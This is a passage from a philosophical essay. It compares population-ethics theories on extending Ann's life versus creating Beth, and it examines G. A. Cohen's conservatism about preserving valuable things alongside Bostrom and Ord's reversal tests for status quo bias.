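Averaging over years instead of lives reverses the conclusion about Ann, because a longer life adds to the number of years but not to the number of lives. In Singer's scenario, too, the average happiness in any given year is higher without the drug, even though each person has a better life with it. But averaging over years has a strange implication of its own. Suppose Beth will never exist, and Ann can live to either 80 or 160. Dying at 80 gives an average of 1.0, and living to 160 gives 0.9. Averaging over years therefore implies that it would be better for Ann to die at 80, even though she would lose eighty good years and nobody would take her place.

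### Critical levels

On a critical-level theory, the value of a life is its lifetime well-being minus the critical level, so the level is subtracted once for Ann's long life and twice for the two shorter lives. With a level of 10, Ann's life scores 134 and the two shorter lives score 140 together. With a level of 30, the scores are 114 and 100. The figure of 16 in the table is the difference in total well-being before the critical level is subtracted, and the two lives score higher only if the extra subtraction is smaller than that.

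John Broome, a philosopher and economist, defends a theory of this kind. He imagines a couple who can either extend the life of the child they have or have another baby. Many people would find it obvious that the couple should extend the child's life, even if both options contain the same total well-being. A positive critical level supports this judgment. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, examines whether the theory gives this answer for the right reason.

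Arrhenius removes the drop in quality from the comparison. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years, and another five billion then do the same. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Every year is equally good, so the total view ranks the outcomes equally. A critical-level view with any positive level ranks the longer lives higher, because it subtracts that level once for each life and this outcome has five billion fewer lives.

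But the critical-level theory would rank the two outcomes the same way if they had no people in common, in which case nobody would lose years by dying at 100. Arrhenius thinks most people are moved by a reluctance to make someone worse off when nobody else benefits. He tests this by changing Broome's example so that the couple will have a second child either way. They can give their existing child a long life and the new child a short one, or let the existing child die early and have a different second child who lives long. The critical-level theory ranks these options equally, since both contain one long life and one short one. Arrhenius expects most people to prefer the first. He also accepts the philosopher Krister Bykvist's point that our reaction may come from beliefs about parents' duties to the children they already have, which would make it poor evidence about which outcome is better.

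The theory also implies that it is better to concentrate suffering in fewer lives. One life of 160 equally bad years ranks above two lives of 80 such years each, because the second life incurs a further penalty. Anyone who thinks we should give priority to the worst off will reject this.

Arrhenius thinks the height of the critical level is the decisive problem. Suppose the couple's child will have eighty very good years if they have no more children, but forty-one if they have another baby, who would have eighty. Having the baby adds 41 to the total, so it is better unless the critical level is at least 41. A level that high makes many good lives count as bad additions to the world. If it were 50, someone with forty very good years would count as −10, and someone in torment with a lifetime well-being of −100 would count as −150. Creating sixteen people with forty very good years each would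 then be worse than creating the tormented person.

A lower critical level makes this less severe, but Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that it brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion. For any happy population, there would be a better one in which everyone is only just above the critical level. If that level is barely above zero, this is hardly more acceptable than the repugnant conclusion itself.

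One way out is to replace the single critical level with a range. According to *Population Ethics*, adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly equally good either. On one version, one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. A range from 0 to 50 includes levels on both sides of 16, so neither of Ann's two futures would be better than the other. This view avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, but it does not imply that an idyllic world is better than a vast one full of lives barely worth living, and it does not settle what Ann's doctors should do.

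### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On the prior existence view, Ann's 144 or 80 counts because she exists whatever happens, but Beth's 80 does not because she exists in only one of the outcomes. The view favours developing Singer's drug for the sake of people alive now. It gives much less guidance about later generations, because the drug would affect which people were ever born.

McMahan objects that a prior existence version of preference utilitarianism gives us no reason not to create a miserable life. This objection applies to prior existence views whatever well-being consists in. Suppose Ann could gain one unit of well-being, but only if Beth came into existence and spent eighty years in agony. On a prior existence view, we should create Beth, because only Ann's gain counts.

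Greaves, who calls the view necessitarianism, describes a second problem. Suppose Ann and Beth will both exist, and we can either give Ann 80 years of life and Beth 1, or give Ann 79 and Beth 80. Both people count, so the second outcome is better. But if we add a third option in which Beth is never born, she is no longer someone who exists in every available outcome. Only Ann then counts, and the first outcome becomes better than the second. It is hard to believe that adding an option nobody takes could make 79 years of Beth's life irrelevant.

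A different theory gives Ann priority without ignoring Beth. Arrhenius calls it comparativism and says that several people, including Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom, suggested it to him in conversation. It starts with total well-being and subtracts something whenever a person is worse off than she could have been. Ann is 64 worse off if she dies at 80. If we subtract that in full, the two shorter lives are worth 160 − 64 = 96, which is less than 144. Ann's long life is better as long as we give her loss more than a quarter of its full weight. If Beth were miserable, that would count too, because her misery would lower the total.

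Comparativism can also favour longer lives for people who do not yet exist, unlike a simple preference for people who are already alive. Arrhenius imagines a woman who can have two fertilised eggs implanted, each of which will become a child who lives to 100. If she has only one implanted, a new therapy will allow that child to live to 200. Both options give 200 years of life in total, but the child who could have had 200 years would be worse off with 100, so comparativism favours implanting one.

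But comparativism can also favour shorter lives. In another of Arrhenius's cases, an energy policy would lengthen the lives of people now alive, but its waste would shorten the lives of later people, who would exist only if the policy went ahead. Without the policy, different people would live later, and they would have longer lives. Comparativism can favour the policy even if it slightly reduces total well-being and makes lifespans less equal, because only the people now alive could be worse off than they would otherwise have been. A comparativist can accept this result in order to avoid such losses, but it should make anyone who adopted the theory because long lives are good uncomfortable.

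Large numbers are a problem for comparativism too. Arrhenius imagines ten people who each have 10 units of well-being, and compares this with an outcome in which the same ten have 1 unit each and so do two hundred new people. The first outcome is worth 100. In the second, the original ten contribute 10 − 90 = −80 once their loss is subtracted, and the newcomers contribute 200, for a total of 120. So comparativism favours the second outcome, although the original people lose nine-tenths of their well-being. It would do so with any number of newcomers above 180. Giving losses more weight, like choosing a larger k, only raises that number.

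If avoiding losses had lexical priority instead, sparing one existing person an extra pinprick on her fifth birthday would matter more than whether a vast future population had excellent lives or lives barely worth living. Arrhenius concludes that comparativism either supports life extension weakly or has unacceptable implications in supporting it.

### Whether existing can be better for Beth

Comparativism treats Ann and Beth differently because Ann can be worse off than she might have been, while Beth loses nothing if she never exists. Broome makes the stronger claim that existing cannot be better for Beth than never existing. In a passage Arrhenius quotes, he argues that if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for that to be worse for. McMahan gave the same reason about the calf.

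Arrhenius later joined the Swedish philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in rejecting this argument. They hold that one state can be better for Beth than another only if she exists. If she does exist, existing can be better for her than never existing. If she had never existed, this comparison would not have held, so never existing would not have been worse for her. They deny Broome's assumption that if the comparison is true when Beth exists, a corresponding one must be true when she does not. They suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Beth and could prefer, for her sake, that she exist.

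This reply seems logically sound, but it is compatible with giving Ann priority. Even if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, nobody is worse off if Ann lives to 160 and Beth is never born, whereas Ann is worse off if she dies at 80. Their view mainly undermines the claim that Beth, once she exists, could have no reason to regard her existence as a benefit.

McMahan's distinction between "good" and "better" raises a similar question, because it allows Beth's life to be good or bad for her without comparing it with nonexistence. *Population Ethics* observes that counting such goods in full could lead back to the total view. Many people therefore count the badness of miserable lives but give no weight to the goodness of happy ones. This view rules out creating a miserable Beth. In its simplest form, however, it also implies that an empty world would be better than one in which nearly everyone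 has an excellent life and a few have a rare disease that makes life not worth living.

### Replacing everyone

The total view implies the same about billions of people like Ann. Suppose eight billion people are 80 years old, and each has 64 units of well-being ahead of them. If someone painlessly killed them all and created eight billion people like Beth, the total would rise by 16 for each person killed, or 128 billion. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this objection to the total view in 1984, in a version where the newcomers were only as happy as the people they replaced. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) says philosophers have neglected it since.

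Knutsson mainly discusses the opposite theory, negative utilitarianism, on which we should only minimise suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have objected that it would require anyone who could painlessly kill everyone to do so. Many of those critics prefer traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has implications at least as bad. In one of his cases, it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. In another, the world is already a paradise without suffering, and killing everyone in it would still be right if their successors would be happier. The new world could even contain more suffering than the old one, as long as it contained enough extra happiness.

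Some utilitarians might accept the conclusion and try to make it sound less terrible. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defends the total view, has written warmly about humanity giving way to happier and wiser beings. But Knutsson acknowledges that Tännsjö does not propose killing anyone and may have a gradual, peaceful change in mind. Knutsson thinks killing seems easiest to justify when it prevents something bad, as when a vet ends an injured animal's suffering or a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill. Creating additional happiness seems a much weaker justification for killing.

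This contrast counts against traditional utilitarianism, though Knutsson's own outlook makes it look larger than it may be. He finds it plausible that positive well-being does not exist, and reports that even his major accomplishments brought mainly relief. Someone who thinks happiness is a real good will regard failing to create it as a real loss, but can still find it hard to believe that avoiding this loss would justify killing everyone.

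Utilitarians can also reply that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in practice, because they have strong reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values, and few plans are more likely to provoke resistance. Knutsson grants this, but notes that negative utilitarians can say the same. The reply also doesn't answer the objection as he states it, since his cases stipulate that the replacement succeeds and increases well-being. The reply concerns T, the transition cost, and anyone who relies on it must accept that the killing would be right if T were small enough.

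Hare's version of utilitarianism offers a subtler defence. He thought we usually produce better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating the consequences of each act. A good utilitarian would therefore develop a character that made mass killing unthinkable. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, even if a good person could not bring herself to do it. He adds that the best character might differ from person to person. If enough well-being were at stake, it could be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to kill.

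Traditional utilitarians cannot appeal to constraints against killing, because they think the best outcome determines what is right. Adopting a different theory of population value may not help them much. If two people like Beth could replace each person like Ann, comparativism with losses at full weight would favour the exchange by 176 to 144, and so would a critical-level theory with any level below 48. The prior existence view would still oppose it, but only because it gives no weight to the newcomers' lives.

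## Reasons to keep what already exists

Theories of population value compare amounts of well-being, so they are of little use to a museum deciding whether to replace a statue. Suppose a sculptor offers to melt down a fine bronze and use the metal to cast a slightly better one. Nobody would die, and visitors would see a more beautiful statue, but many people would still say the museum should refuse. Cohen thought they would be right, for a reason that also applies to people and institutions.

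Cohen was a socialist who remained firmly opposed to the British Conservative Party. Otsuka (2012) recounts in his *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection that Cohen began to defend conservatism with a small "c" after someone proposed that All Souls, his Oxford college, accept outside money. Others later persuaded him to write about a fictional college, in case readers mocked the argument as special pleading for a privileged institution. Otsuka restored the name All Souls and remarked that he was saving something valuable.

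### Valuing a statue and valuing its beauty

Cohen discusses three ideas. The first is that a person can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value in it. The second is that a person can value something because of its special relation to her. The third is that we should accept some things as given, because not everything can or should serve our aims. Most of his essay concerns the first idea.

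His argument depends on the difference between a thing and the value it bears. If the museum cares only about how much beauty its rooms contain, it has nothing to regret after replacing the old statue with a more beautiful one. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Cohen objects that anyone who happily makes this exchange treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". That mistakes the kind of value the statue has, because a vessel is useful for what it holds, while a fine statue has noninstrumental value. Cohen also points out that we cannot decide to *cherish* a thing only until something better comes along, though we can decide to value it on those terms. We might predict that our affection will end when a better statue arrives, but someone who plans to drop the old one at that point does not cherish it now.

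Nebel accepts that we should care about things themselves and not only about their value, but he denies that this gives us a reason to keep them, citing cases like Princess Diana's dresses. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, makes the same point with an example from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Jill is a painter who cares about making particular paintings. She has no interest in the total amount of art in the world and little interest in preserving old paintings. She might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill does not treat paintings as vessels for value, but she is not a conservative, so Cohen needs a further reason for favouring existing paintings over those Jill could make.

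### How much extra weight existing things get

Cohen does not think we should keep everything. He wants us to refuse a better replacement only "within limits", and calls conservatism "an expensive taste" because conservatives give up some value in order to keep valuable things. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the posthumous collection, expresses the limit as a formula. Let B be the extra weight that a thing gets because it exists. Leaving transition costs aside, replacement is better when

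N > L + B

Suppose the old statue is worth 100 and B is 20. The museum should then accept a new statue worth 125 and refuse one worth 115. These figures are illustrative, since Cohen does not say how large B is or how it depends on a thing's value.

How the bonus depends on an object's value matters when a museum cannot save everything from a fire. If every valuable object gets the same bonus of 5, ten prints worth 9 each count as 90 + 50 = 140, and a painting worth 100 counts as 105. The museum would then have to save the prints, even though the painting is worth more than all of them together. If the bonus instead rises steeply with value, the museum could have to save one masterpiece and let a more valuable collection of minor works burn.

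According to Bader, Cohen's preference also covers things that do not exist yet, if they will exist whatever we choose. If the museum is certain to replace its old statue with a particular new one, both statues get the extra weight, and there is no special reason to regret the change. Bader then supposes that the old statue will certainly go, but the museum can choose which of two new ones replaces it. Presumably there is still no special reason for regret. But neither new statue is certain to exist, because the museum could choose the other. It is certain only that *some* statue will stand there, so the preference no longer seems to concern particular things. Bader adds that Cohen leaves it unclear what to do when a replacement is certain but we can delay it, as when the farmer will raise a calf in the stall whenever the cow dies.

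Bader also objects that the new statue, once cast, will exist too. Before the exchange, the museum compares 120 for the old statue with 115 for the new one, and should refuse. Afterwards, the new statue has its own bonus and counts as 135. Cohen could reply that a bonus doesn't count in a choice if it depends on that choice. The museum should then oppose the exchange beforehand and welcome it afterwards. That change of attitude may be reasonable, since parents can be glad to have a child they had good reason not to conceive. But it is hard to see how B could be an ordinary part of a statue's value if the right total depends on when we add it up.

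The bonus can also protect mistakes. Suppose the museum can choose between new statues worth 115 and 125. It should take the one worth 125, because only that one beats 120. If it wrongly takes the one worth 115 and the sculptor later offers the other again, switching would gain only 10, which is less than B, so the museum should keep the statue it was wrong to accept.

Bader also asks whether existing *bad* things count as worse because they exist. If they do, an existing ugly statue worth −10 might count as −15. Replacing it with an uglier one worth −14 would then be an improvement. But the new statue would count as −19 once it existed, so it would be better to replace it with one worth −18, and so on without end. Cohen could confine the bonus to good things, but he would need to explain why existence matters only for them.

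Bader thinks these problems arise because Cohen tries to show that things matter apart from their value by assigning them more value. He finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect.

### Three kinds of conservatism

Nebel distinguishes three kinds of value conservatism. Each implies that we have a pro tanto reason to preserve a thing even when something at least as good could replace it, but they differ on which things we have this reason to preserve, and why.

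On *existential conservatism*, Nebel's name for Cohen's position, we have this reason whenever an existing thing has noninstrumental value.

According to *attitudinal conservatism*, which Nebel draws from Scheffler, we have a reason to keep something whenever we value it and it is worth valuing. Part of valuing a thing is seeing yourself as having reasons to protect it. Scheffler holds that valuing also involves attachment, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that we can be acquainted only with things that exist. On his view, the museum's curators can therefore value the old statue now, but not the one the sculptor would cast.

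Nebel proposes *object-affecting conservatism*, which applies to things with status-value, meaning things worth caring about for their own sake, as people are. If survival is good *for* such a thing, that gives us a reason to preserve it, even if its replacement would be no less worth caring about for its own sake.

The table applies all three to Nebel's cases. In each case except the first, he thinks we should not keep what exists.

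| Case | What seems right | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine statue or a slightly better one | Keep the old statue | Reason to keep it | Reason to keep it, if we value it | Reason to keep it, if survival is good for a statue |
| A pavement drawing that the artist meant to fade | Let it fade | Reason to preserve it | No reason, if we value it as temporary | No reason, if lasting for ever is not good for it |
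| A pleasant sensation or a slightly better one | Take the better one | Reason to keep the old one | No reason, because we are not attached to it | No reason, because pleasure lacks status-value |
| A forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* or the lost original | Recover the original | Reason to keep the forgery, none to recover the original | Unclear, because nobody alive has read the original | Recover it, if it is more worth caring about than the forgery |
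| All Souls just after it has changed beyond recognition | Change it back | Reason to keep the new college | Change it back, while people are attached to the old one | Change it back, if the old college is more worth caring about |

### Where each version fails

Existential conservatism gives the right answer only about the statue. Cohen might say that a pavement drawing, like a bonfire or a shooting star, is bound by its nature to disappear. Nebel replies that we would have no reason to make the drawing permanent even if we could, and even if it lost no value by lasting. If permanence *would* make it less valuable, and we let it fade for that reason, we are caring about its value instead of the drawing itself, which is the attitude Cohen complains about.

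The sensation is a more serious problem. The pleasure of a warm bath is good in itself and already exists, but someone who could replace it with a slightly more pleasant sensation should do so. Nebel limits the example to bodily pleasures because other pleasures respond to something that matters. A mother enjoying her child's success would not want that feeling replaced by the greater pleasure of a good dinner.

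The last two cases are about restoration. In the *Poetics* case, we find a second book that the medieval philosopher Averroes forged, and we can recover Aristotle's lost original only by destroying the forgery. In the All Souls case, we can reverse the college's transformation just after it happens. Existential conservatism favours the forgery and the new All Souls because they now exist. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view had this implication but regarded it as a shortcoming.

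Attitudinal conservatism does better because attachment to the old college can last for a while after the college is gone. As people grow attached to the new All Souls, they gain a reason to keep it. Nebel thinks this is right, since we need not stay loyal forever to whatever we valued first.

Nebel's main objection to attitudinal conservatism is that it leaves too much out. He does not value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or his readers' children, but he has some reason to prevent their destruction. The harm their loss would do to people who value them does not fully explain this reason. Nebel thinks he should protect what people value, if he can easily do so, even when they would come to value its replacement more and end up very slightly better off overall. Such harm also does not explain why we should protect a great artwork that nobody appreciates, or an untouched wilderness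 on a planet that nobody has visited.

Scheffler's acquaintance requirement also makes it hard to explain attachment to things lost long ago. Nobody alive today is acquainted with the lost book of the *Poetics*, so it is unclear how anyone could be attached to it. If we are instead attached to our thoughts about it, Nebel argues, we could also be attached to our thoughts about a building nobody has built yet, and the preference for what exists would disappear.

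Object-affecting conservatism does not depend on anyone's attitudes, so it can protect the distant wilderness. Its case for restoring originals is weaker than it looks. Quigley points out that Averroes's forgery is plausibly worth less than Aristotle's book, and a Christian rock label worth less than the old All Souls, so we don't need conservatism to explain why we should restore the originals. For a fair test, the new All Souls must be at least as valuable as the old one. It would then presumably have status-value too, and closing it would be bad for it. The loss to the old college has already happened, so if anything Nebel's view seems to favour the new one. Nebel allows that we might have some reason not to destroy a successor, and that the right choice depends on the case.

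### What can be good for a statue

To argue for preserving the bronze statue, Nebel must assume both that it is worth caring about for its own sake, apart from anyone who enjoys it, and that events can be good or bad for it. The second assumption is not enough by itself. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but we have no reason to want them to go well, because the party is not worth caring about for its own sake. Pleasure is good for the people who feel it, but it has no good of its own for us to protect.

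Philosophers disagree about which things have a good of their own. On a narrow view, only sentient beings do. Richard Kraut extends the idea to plants, which do better with water and sunlight, and to artefacts, which do better when they can serve their purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that things can be good even for any inanimate object, depending on what people want from it. Nebel prefers the wider views but does not insist on them. He supports them by comparing damage with destruction. If dumping radioactive waste in an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem, bulldozing it is worse. If breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, ending the friendship is worse. Chipping a sculpture is bad for it, and grinding it up is worse.

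These comparisons may show only that we have standards for what counts as a healthy ecosystem or an undamaged sculpture. Nebel notes that L. W. Sumner, a philosopher of well-being, allows that mountains and stars can fare better or worse by some standard of perfection. But Sumner doubts that this gives us any reason to want them to fare better, because they have no point of view. Anyone who shares this doubt will not accept that the museum should keep its statue for the statue's sake.

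Nebel argues that survival can be good for the old statue without existence being equally good for the new one. The argument extends to all things the disputed claim that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. If that is right, the new statue's own good gives the museum no reason to create it. Survival can still be better for an existing thing because it makes the thing's whole history go better, just as a longer life can be better for a person without any comparison between living and being dead.

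The case for object-affecting conservatism is therefore much stronger for the cow than for the statue. Almost everyone agrees that a cow's life can go well or badly for her, and the reason to keep her alive is the individual-affecting one that McMahan describes. The case for keeping artworks, institutions and breeds depends on the more controversial assumptions.

### History as a kind of value

A consequentialist may be able to agree with Cohen about what to keep without any of these principles, because she can count a thing's history as part of its value, as with Sass's historic building. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is plausibly worth more than an identical pen from the same box. The traditions of All Souls may also be valuable in themselves, and they probably raise its members' morale. If a modernised college would be worth less once we count all this, the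 consequentialist will also want to keep the old one, so Cohen's case is not a counterexample to her view.

In *Faking Nature* (1982), the environmental philosopher Robert Elliot argues that some of a landscape's value depends on its origin. Mining companies sometimes promise to restore the land after mining it. Elliot supposes that they succeed completely, with the same contours, plants and animals as before. He thinks something of value would still be missing, because we value a wild place partly for its unbroken natural history. He compares the restored landscape to a perfect forgery of a painting. A visitor who admired a forest and then learned that a company had replanted it after strip mining could reasonably feel cheated, even though the trees were real. Elliot claims only that restoration does not fully make up for the damage, not that it would be better to leave the land in ruins.

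Under the neutral rule, the forest's natural origin counts toward L, and the company's replanted forest cannot add the same value to N. A consequentialist who accepts Elliot's view of value can therefore oppose the mine. But if a volcanic eruption were about to destroy an ancient forest and make room for a slightly richer one that would grow naturally, Elliot's argument would provide no reason to protect the existing forest, because both would have natural origins.

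Origin also explains the *Poetics* case better than existence does. We want the lost book because Aristotle wrote it, and that would still be true after centuries of absence. But origin doesn't explain why we should reverse the changes at All Souls, since the changed college has the same founder as the old one.

Conservatives could return to the example of the old building, whose replacement is stipulated to have exactly the same value. Sass expects the consequentialist to answer that people who want to keep the old building still think it is more valuable, and so are ignoring the stipulation. He therefore compares preserving a thing with creating it.

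Suppose a town can keep an old cathedral or replace it with a theme park. The park would bring in money and give children something to do, but it may seem right to keep the cathedral. Now suppose the site is empty, and the town can build either the park or a very similar cathedral that will eventually acquire the same historical significance. To make the comparison fair, Sass imagines that planning rules delay the park's opening until the new cathedral would have acquired that significance. In this case, it may seem right to build the park. Sass gives the reasons the following weights to show how both judgements could be correct.

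| Option | Weight of the reason |
|---|---|
| Preserve the existing cathedral | 98 |
| Build the theme park | 95 |
| Build a similar cathedral | 90 |

A consequentialist who thinks the strength of a reason always matches the value at stake cannot accept this pattern, because she would have to give a cathedral of the same value the same weight in both choices. She could say that existence itself makes the old cathedral more valuable. Sass finds this odd, since nobody thinks a cinema or a happy state of mind is more valuable because it has been around for a while.

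He suggests that we owe respect to our shared heritage. Demolishing a memorial to a major war to build a theme park would disrespect the dead, but a town that had never built the memorial could put up a smaller one and spend the rest on the park without disrespecting them. Avoiding disrespect is often more urgent than showing respect, and we don't respect a heritage by producing as many future monuments as possible. This explains why preserving and creating might have different weights. It also explains why we preserve memorials to genocides, even though the genocides are not admirable parts of our past. But it covers far fewer things than Cohen had in mind, since a statue finished yesterday might be very beautiful without belonging to anyone's heritage.

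The cathedral example also makes it difficult to compare only impartial reasons, even if we are told to. In any real town, some people will have married in the existing cathedral or held a parent's funeral there, which gives them an attachment to it that nobody yet has to its possible replacement.

### Whether existence alone can be a reason

O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that our judgements about Cohen's examples do not favour conservatism over ordinary theories of value. He proposes a different test, Mirrored Histories, that removes the usual alternative explanations.

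Quigley describes a simplified version with two histories of the universe. In the first, a valuable object has always existed but is destroyed at a certain moment. In the second, the same object is created at that moment and lasts forever. Because the past and the future are both endless, the object exists for equally long in each history. The only difference is that it is destroyed in the first and created in the second.

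You might prefer the history without destruction because you would like to have the object around. To exclude this motive, O'Brien supposes that the object exists throughout your conscious life in both histories. In one it disappears just after you lose consciousness for good, and in the other it appears just before you first become conscious. If you still prefer the history without destruction, O'Brien thinks your preference supports Cohen.

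The test may support Cohen only weakly. Quigley doubts that a person who saw no difference between the two histories would be making a serious mistake, whereas Cohen believed that everyone sane has some conservative feelings. The preference might also come from liking stories that improve over time rather than from a sense that we owe something to existing things. The test also doesn't involve replacement, so a person might mildly prefer a universe without destruction and still think a better statue was a good enough reason to melt down the old one.

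### Attachment and accepting the given

Quigley thinks that if everyone sane has conservative feelings, the explanation for them must be something more ordinary than a thing's mere existence. We become attached to things as we grow familiar with them. Someone who spends weeks rebuilding a car's engine can become attached to it quickly, while attachment to a home usually builds over years of everyday use. Losing something we are attached to hurts, and we need time before we can value something else in its place.

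This account starts from Scheffler's but drops two of his conditions. The thing need not be valuable apart from our attachment to it. Cohen wanted to keep a favourite pencil eraser, and Quigley sees no reason to treat that wish as a different kind of conservatism. The thing also need not still exist, because we remain familiar with a childhood home after someone has torn it down. The reason to restore it is strong at first and fades as we form new attachments. This fits the case of All Souls after it has changed, even when the new college is just as valuable as the old.

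Quigley accepts that we could then have reason to favour a few things before they exist. Suppose someone has spent years designing her dream house, down to the furniture. It would be better to build her that house than a very different one that was slightly better by objective standards, even if she would eventually like the other one a little more. Nebel regarded the possibility of attachment to future things as a problem for Scheffler. Quigley welcomes it because we can know an imagined house as well as a real one but rarely do, which explains, without a strict rule, why we usually favour existing things.

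Much of what Quigley describes belongs in T in the neutral rule. If the museum melts down its statue, the distress of regular visitors who miss it counts against the exchange, and any pleasure they would get from coming to love the new one counts in favour. A utilitarian could accept all of this, and Quigley says his account is compatible with a sophisticated attempt to maximise value. But a utilitarian could also ask why we should not train ourselves to form fewer attachments, so that replacing things would hurt less.

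Quigley answers with Cohen's idea that we should accept some things as given. Cohen called the wish to master everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". In Quigley's more practical version, someone who is always looking for improvements, even if she often finds them, will probably be less happy than someone who can enjoy what she has. A good husband is not ready to leave his wife for a woman who has slightly more of the same qualities. He may still have reason to leave a bad marriage, and Quigley agrees that we should sometimes strive for improvement. So being disposed to keep things can be good for us even if it sometimes leads us to turn down a better replacement. This is a reason to have the disposition, much as Hare thought a good utilitarian should follow firm rules, but it does not make each refusal the best choice.

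Nebel would object that nobody is attached to an undiscovered wilderness. Quigley doubts that a theory of conservatism needs to explain why we should protect such a place. Most people have conservative feelings about their homes and towns, but they also eat factory-farmed pigs, which have a much clearer claim to moral concern than a distant planet does. He suggests that if remote things do matter in themselves, we could say that they have moral rights or weaker claims, without appealing to conservatism.

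The disagreement would affect what the museum should do with a statue locked in a storeroom for so long that nobody remembers it. If the sculptor can melt it down and cast a slightly better one, attachment gives the museum no reason to refuse, and heritage gives it little reason unless the statue has a notable history. Cohen would still object to the exchange, but Nebel could object only if being melted down is bad for the statue in a way that matters.

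## Whether the preference for what exists is a bias

A curator who refuses to melt down a forgotten statue may have a good reason, or she may just like things the way they are. Bostrom and Ord proposed two tests for whether a preference like hers is a mistake. Their main example is a safe and affordable way of raising everybody's intelligence.

### The reversal test

Some critics expect that raising intelligence would do more harm than good, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether *lowering* everybody's intelligence would be good, and hardly anyone thinks so. The critics must then believe that our present intelligence is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few possible levels of intelligence are local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours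 were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the critics should explain why it is, and that if they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer what exists. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, because evolution would have weeded out worse ones. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this argument applies to intelligence. Big brains use a lot of energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and big heads made birth more dangerous before caesarean sections. Evolution also favours traits that help people leave descendants, and those traits don't necessarily help them live well.

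It makes sense to oppose changing people's height in either direction. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit to make up for it. The philosopher Michael Sandel may also pass the test, though for a different reason. He objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever child they get, and he seems to want parents to have *less* control over their children's traits than they have now.

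In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, worried that very long lives might be worth less to the people living them, and briefly considered whether lifespans had already grown too long. It said that it would not favour shortening them, denied that the present average was ideal, and dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord say that if the Council thought both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it needed to explain why.

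### The double reversal test

A critic can pass the first test by pointing to the disruption or risk of a change, but we easily exaggerate both when we already dislike the change. Bostrom and Ord therefore describe a case where the critic has to weigh them twice.

Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, and people's brains begin to recover. Because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Should they add new poison to the water to keep their intelligence at its current level?

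Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add new poison to the water. But if people leave the water alone, they end up as intelligent as enhancement would have made them had there never been any poison. So anyone who would accept the therapy and refuse the new poison has a strong reason to think that enhancement would have been good in the first place. If the costs and risks of greater intelligence outweighed the benefits, it would make sense to keep the water poisoned.

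A critic could say that people would be used to the therapy by then, but Bostrom and Ord doubt this would make much difference. Another could fear that one enhancement would lead to more. Bostrom and Ord reply by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, until people are far more intelligent than we are. They ask at which point anyone should have withheld the therapy or kept the poison, and it is hard to name one.

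### Swapping one statue for another

We can reverse a choice between two things even if, unlike levels of intelligence, they don't lie on a scale. Suppose a museum owns statue A, and the curator refuses to replace it with statue B. We then ask whether she would replace B with A if the museum owned B instead.

If she would swap the other statue for A, she may just think A is better. If she would refuse that swap too, she can't be going by the amount of value alone, because then she would accept whichever swap got her the better statue, or not mind either way if they were equally good. (She might find the statues too different to compare, but then a small improvement to the one on offer probably wouldn't change her mind either.) To rule out transition costs, we can add that the exchange is free and instant, and that nobody has grown fond of either statue. If she still refuses both swaps, her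 preference depends on which statue already exists.

This result is consistent with Cohen's conservatism, which recommends refusing both exchanges. The pattern also doesn't always look like a cognitive error. A father would refuse to exchange his daughter for the girl next door, and if the girl next door had been his daughter, he would have refused to give her up too. But this case differs from that of a forgotten statue, because the father has a relationship with his daughter and nobody has one with the statue.

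The double reversal test is less useful here. The therapy makes up for the poison because nobody minds how much of their intelligence comes from the genes they were born with and how much from treatment. Saying that a new statue makes up for the loss of an old one in the same way assumes that the old one was replaceable, which the conservative denies.

### A bias that might be rational

In his 2015 article, Nebel defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and asks whether that can be rational. He does not think that being the status quo is itself a reason, but we may have a deeper reason to prefer a thing only while it exists. If we have reason to preserve existing things of value, someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence can say that either change would damage something we already have, such as our way of life. Nebel calls this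 a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence could still outweigh the damage.

Cohen hoped to avoid the reversal test because it concerns only consequences, whereas his view concerns how we should treat valuable things. Nebel thinks Cohen dismisses the test too quickly. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and the only way to save them is to take a lifebuoy from my mother, who will then drown. Counting only deaths, the outcome is better if I take it. But Nebel finds it plausible that the world in which I leave it with her is better overall, partly because I act rightly in it. If acting rightly can make an outcome better, then rightly preserving a statue can too, so Cohen's view does have implications for consequences.

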